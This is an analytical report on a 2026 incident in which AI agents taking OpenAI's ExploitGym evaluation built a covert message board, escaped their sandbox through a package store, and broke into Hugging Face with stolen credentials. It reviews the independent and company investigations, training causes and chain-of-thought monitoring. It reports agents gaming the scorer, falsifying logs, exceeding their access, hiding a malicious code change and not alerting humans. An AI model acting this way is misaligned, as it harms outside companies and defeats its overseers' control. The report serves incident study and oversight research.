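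The agency was also slow, first contacting OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. In an earlier audit, ANAO, Australia's national audit office, had found that 82% of the government bodies it covered said they had an incident response plan. Services Australia had agreed to ten of its recommendations. A plan that starts when staff detect an attack is little help if they first learn of the attack through an email from the company whose agent carried it out.

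In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of its review. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends only that officials consider reporting deadlines and sets no rule or starting date, although several news reports described this as a new duty to report incidents. The government plans to put binding safeguards into an AI law in 2027, with a new regulator that can fine companies. A 48-hour deadline counted from discovery would have removed most of the 29 days after OpenAI discovered the intrusion, but none of the 54 days before that, when the company couldn't report it because it hadn't noticed it.

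## Reconstructing what agents did: the Hugging Face case

OpenAI learned of the Medicare access only by reviewing old runs. Investigators had a similar but larger job after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had the messages, most of the agents' chains of thought and the company's help, so the case is a good test of how much anyone can explain afterwards.

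A full explanation has to cover what the agents did, what reasons they gave, whether those reasons caused their actions, and how training led them to act this way. The evidence is good for what they did and gets weaker for each question after that.

### Warnings before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to obtain a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in. The agents had no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network and that all the agents shared.

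OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, describes similar conduct in training runs that spring. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent used Artifactory to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get online.

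Staff noticed several signs of this:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | no response reported |
| 27 June | an alert about scanning inside the research network, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
| 5 July | after an outage, signs that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory | took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
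| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | an alert about unusual account activity | stopped the ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting incidents. Responders had known about the board since 27 June, so this was partly a failure to pass information on.

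The staff also treated the break-in of early July as an ordinary security fault. They worked out how the agents had got in, closed those routes and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. This was not enough, because the flaw was not the only cause. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while it could reach the message board and the internet, and its agents found a new way to leave messages on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. Asking why the agents broke in, as well as how, would have given the staff reason to expect another attempt.

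### From a request for help to an attack

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested how to calculate the flag for any task from public information, and another later confirmed that this worked. The agents could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a model would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI's scorer didn't include it.

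One agent with a large budget handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the board. On 10 July, another agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose internal files, and that afternoon agents began running their own commands on the company's machines. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in. OpenAI reports that the agents went from a single machine to administrator access in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

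This account is reliable because Hugging Face and OpenAI kept separate records that agree on the main points. For example, after its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files. Some details remain unclear. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials in the find of 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. The investigators also don't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs. If so, the attack lost its coordinators by accident, and its decline doesn't show that the agents had finished or given up.

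### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. The three acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

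Their picture of the incident changed as they received more data. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later found that this set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for every agent that had used the board. Some of these were already in the earlier set.

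To test whether the final set of about 1,300 was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one. They identified the agent that wrote the message in 99 cases and the exact action that wrote it in 93. With one miss in 100, the share of messages written by agents missing from the set is unlikely to exceed about 5%. On this last visit, they also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in small-scale cases that were easy to spot. But OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs, but neither resolves the disagreement.

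Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens. If the average were three million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about a century of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to trust much of the rest without checking it.

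Some of the analysis agents' work was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the earlier account might have made the conduct sound too alarming.

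Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The unreleased research model accounted for the rest. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They did find that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This bias is more serious for motives than for events, because investigators can check a reported break-in against Hugging Face's logs but have no second record of why an agent took part.

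A model from another developer could have provided a partial check. If two models search the same transcripts independently, the first finding n₁ cases of some misconduct, the second n₂, and both of them m of the same cases, the total number is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / m

Sol found 96 transcripts with falsified entries, and the investigators know that its search missed at least one real case. If a second model found 80, of which 64 were among Sol's 96, the estimated total would be 120, and the two models together would have missed about eight. That estimate would be too low if some cases were so well hidden that both models missed them, which is likely when agents are trying to hide something.

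### The reasons the agents gave

Sol examined the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour of recruitment. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 as interested in shared equipment or credentials, 25 as citing an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and Sol gave at least 86 of them both of the two most common labels. When Sol had to pick each agent's main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely.

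The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, on the grounds that this would be social engineering, although the agents were already using a computer they had broken into. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

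These excerpts are good evidence that the agents hadn't simply mistaken the attack for part of the test. They are weaker evidence of why the agents joined it, since a chain of thought can omit an influence that changed the decision.

One such influence might be seeing other agents attack. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's server. Perhaps each newcomer judged that the attack had become useful, but the transcripts would look much the same if agents tend to join whatever most of the board is doing and then write down a reason.

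Researchers could tell these apart by giving fresh copies of the agents everything the board had contained about the scorer and Hugging Face, but removing all signs that others were attacking. This would have been the best test of why the main model attacked, but the investigators couldn't run it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model. Even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it, which was a sensible precaution after it had attacked another company.

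Even with the model, the experiment would be expensive. Agents on one board influence one another, so 1,200 of them count as a single observation of group behavior. Suppose researchers ran six groups, changed the conditions for three, and saw attacks only in the three unchanged groups. If the change made no difference, three attacks among six groups would fall in that pattern one time in 20. The experiment would therefore need at least six groups to meet the usual 5% standard, and six would be enough only if the results split this way.

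### What training rewarded

The scope that METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only detailed account is OpenAI's own. OpenAI searched the chains of thought from earlier training runs and found rewarded examples of the same kinds of conduct. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library it was not allowed to see. It exploited a fault in the setup, copied the original and got the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the computer, used them to change the time, and was also rewarded.

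Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model. In one of those runs, attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent in that run, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that the habit of collaborating carried over to improvised channels.

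This history is plausible, and the rewarded examples are specific enough to take seriously, but a rising curve doesn't show that the rewards caused the attack. The model was becoming more capable at the same time, and a more capable model may find more ways to cheat even if nobody rewards it. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to remove the rewarded cheating from the training data, train again and compare the results, and it reports no such comparison.

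OpenAI ran one experiment on instructions. In preliminary tests, when agents took ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, their tendency to break into other systems fell by more than 99%. The company changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't count against the training explanation, because a prompt can suppress a habit that training created.

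### Rival explanations

The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and early news coverage described the attack as theft of answers. METR and Redwood rejected this explanation in a statement to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Cotra had found, to her surprise, that the agents could already produce the flag for any task and attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer.

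The order of events supports METR and Redwood. The agents had confirmed their method for calculating flags before anyone on the board found the Hugging Face credentials, so they didn't need to steal flags. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, though, because a record of a successful attempt would contain a worked solution and might also show what the scorer accepted. An agent could have downloaded such records for either purpose, and many agents wrote about both.

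Another explanation is persistence. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as solved ones. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. This is strong evidence about which agents looked for a way out, but weaker evidence about why, because an agent that is stuck also runs for longer and has more time to come across the board.

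(ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which is more than the 22% that no model has solved. The likeliest reason is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could pass an impossible task through some other flaw.)

Persistence also doesn't explain why some agents helped others by volunteering for experiments that could end their own runs. One of them had a large budget left and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would reject it anyway, so it may have thought it had little to lose. The investigators could check the transcripts they already have to compare how often agents volunteered when they expected to pass and when they expected to fail. If those that expected to pass volunteered just as readily, training in collaboration would be the better explanation.

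The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail. They discussed this rule at length and then tried to get round it, so they were not obeying the goal they had been given. This counts against a last view, that the agents obeyed their goal too well, which OpenAI comes close to when it calls their actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". One can reasonably reply that their real goal was a passing score, but they must have acquired that goal somewhere, so we would still have to ask what training rewarded.

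These explanations can all be partly true. Each predicts a different result if researchers change one thing and run the test again on isolated computers:

| Explanation | Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wanted clues about the scorer | tell them truthfully that it checks only the flag | hardly any attacks |
| Agents wanted worked solutions | give them the scorer's code but no solutions | attacks continue |
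| Impossible tasks kept persistent agents searching | use only long tasks that have a solution | few attacks |
| Training had rewarded cheating and probing | retrain without the rewarded cheating | fewer attacks on the same tasks |
| Agents pursued their stated goal too well | accept an honest report that a task is impossible | agents report it and stop |

On present evidence, the aim of fooling the scorer best explains why the agents chose Hugging Face, and impossible tasks best explain which agents started looking for a way to cheat. Training probably made the agents ready to break into other systems and cooperate with strangers, but this explanation has the least independent evidence.

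### Would an alarm have come a day earlier?

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This narrow claim is believable. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents started the new message board about 60 hours before a Hugging Face server first disclosed its files. An alarm in the first 36 hours would have come more than a day before the breach, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

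But the company doesn't say how it tested the claim, which message or action would have set off the alarm, or how often the monitor raises false alarms. It also built up its monitoring after studying this incident, and a detector nearly always does well on the case that inspired it. A better test would use transcripts from many ordinary runs mixed with incidents that nobody had used to adjust the monitor, with both the detections and the false alarms published. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so even one false alarm per thousand runs would have given staff twenty or more false alarms to check.

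An earlier alarm would have been useless if people had responded as they did in June, when they traced an alert to the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This change could matter more than the monitor, since staff must justify letting the activity continue. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that the monitor may do worse on later models.

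### Records for the next investigation

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July METR proposed giving outside investigators of serious incidents complete transcripts or copies of the agents' environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure the effect. METR doesn't see this as a one-off need, because it had by then documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

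At OpenAI, the investigators eventually received nearly complete transcripts, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't run the main model, search its training data or test the effect of removing any of it. That largely explains why their report covers events and stated reasons well but has little on causes.

The case also showed that transcripts can lack basic information. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours. When hundreds of agents copy one another within minutes, an error of hours can make an effect appear to come before its cause. A record of which messages each agent had read, and when, would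 have helped as much as exact times for each action. Forlini notes that OpenAI also hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents, which anyone trying to repeat the test would need.

Companies should keep these records where agents can't reach them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. A second copy, written to a separate system as each message arrived, would have shown whether they had.

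Keeping the model is harder, because any copy that investigators can run could also attack someone. OpenAI has put the weights in restricted storage and has not said that it destroyed them, so it could still let outsiders run the missing experiments on computers with no outside connection.
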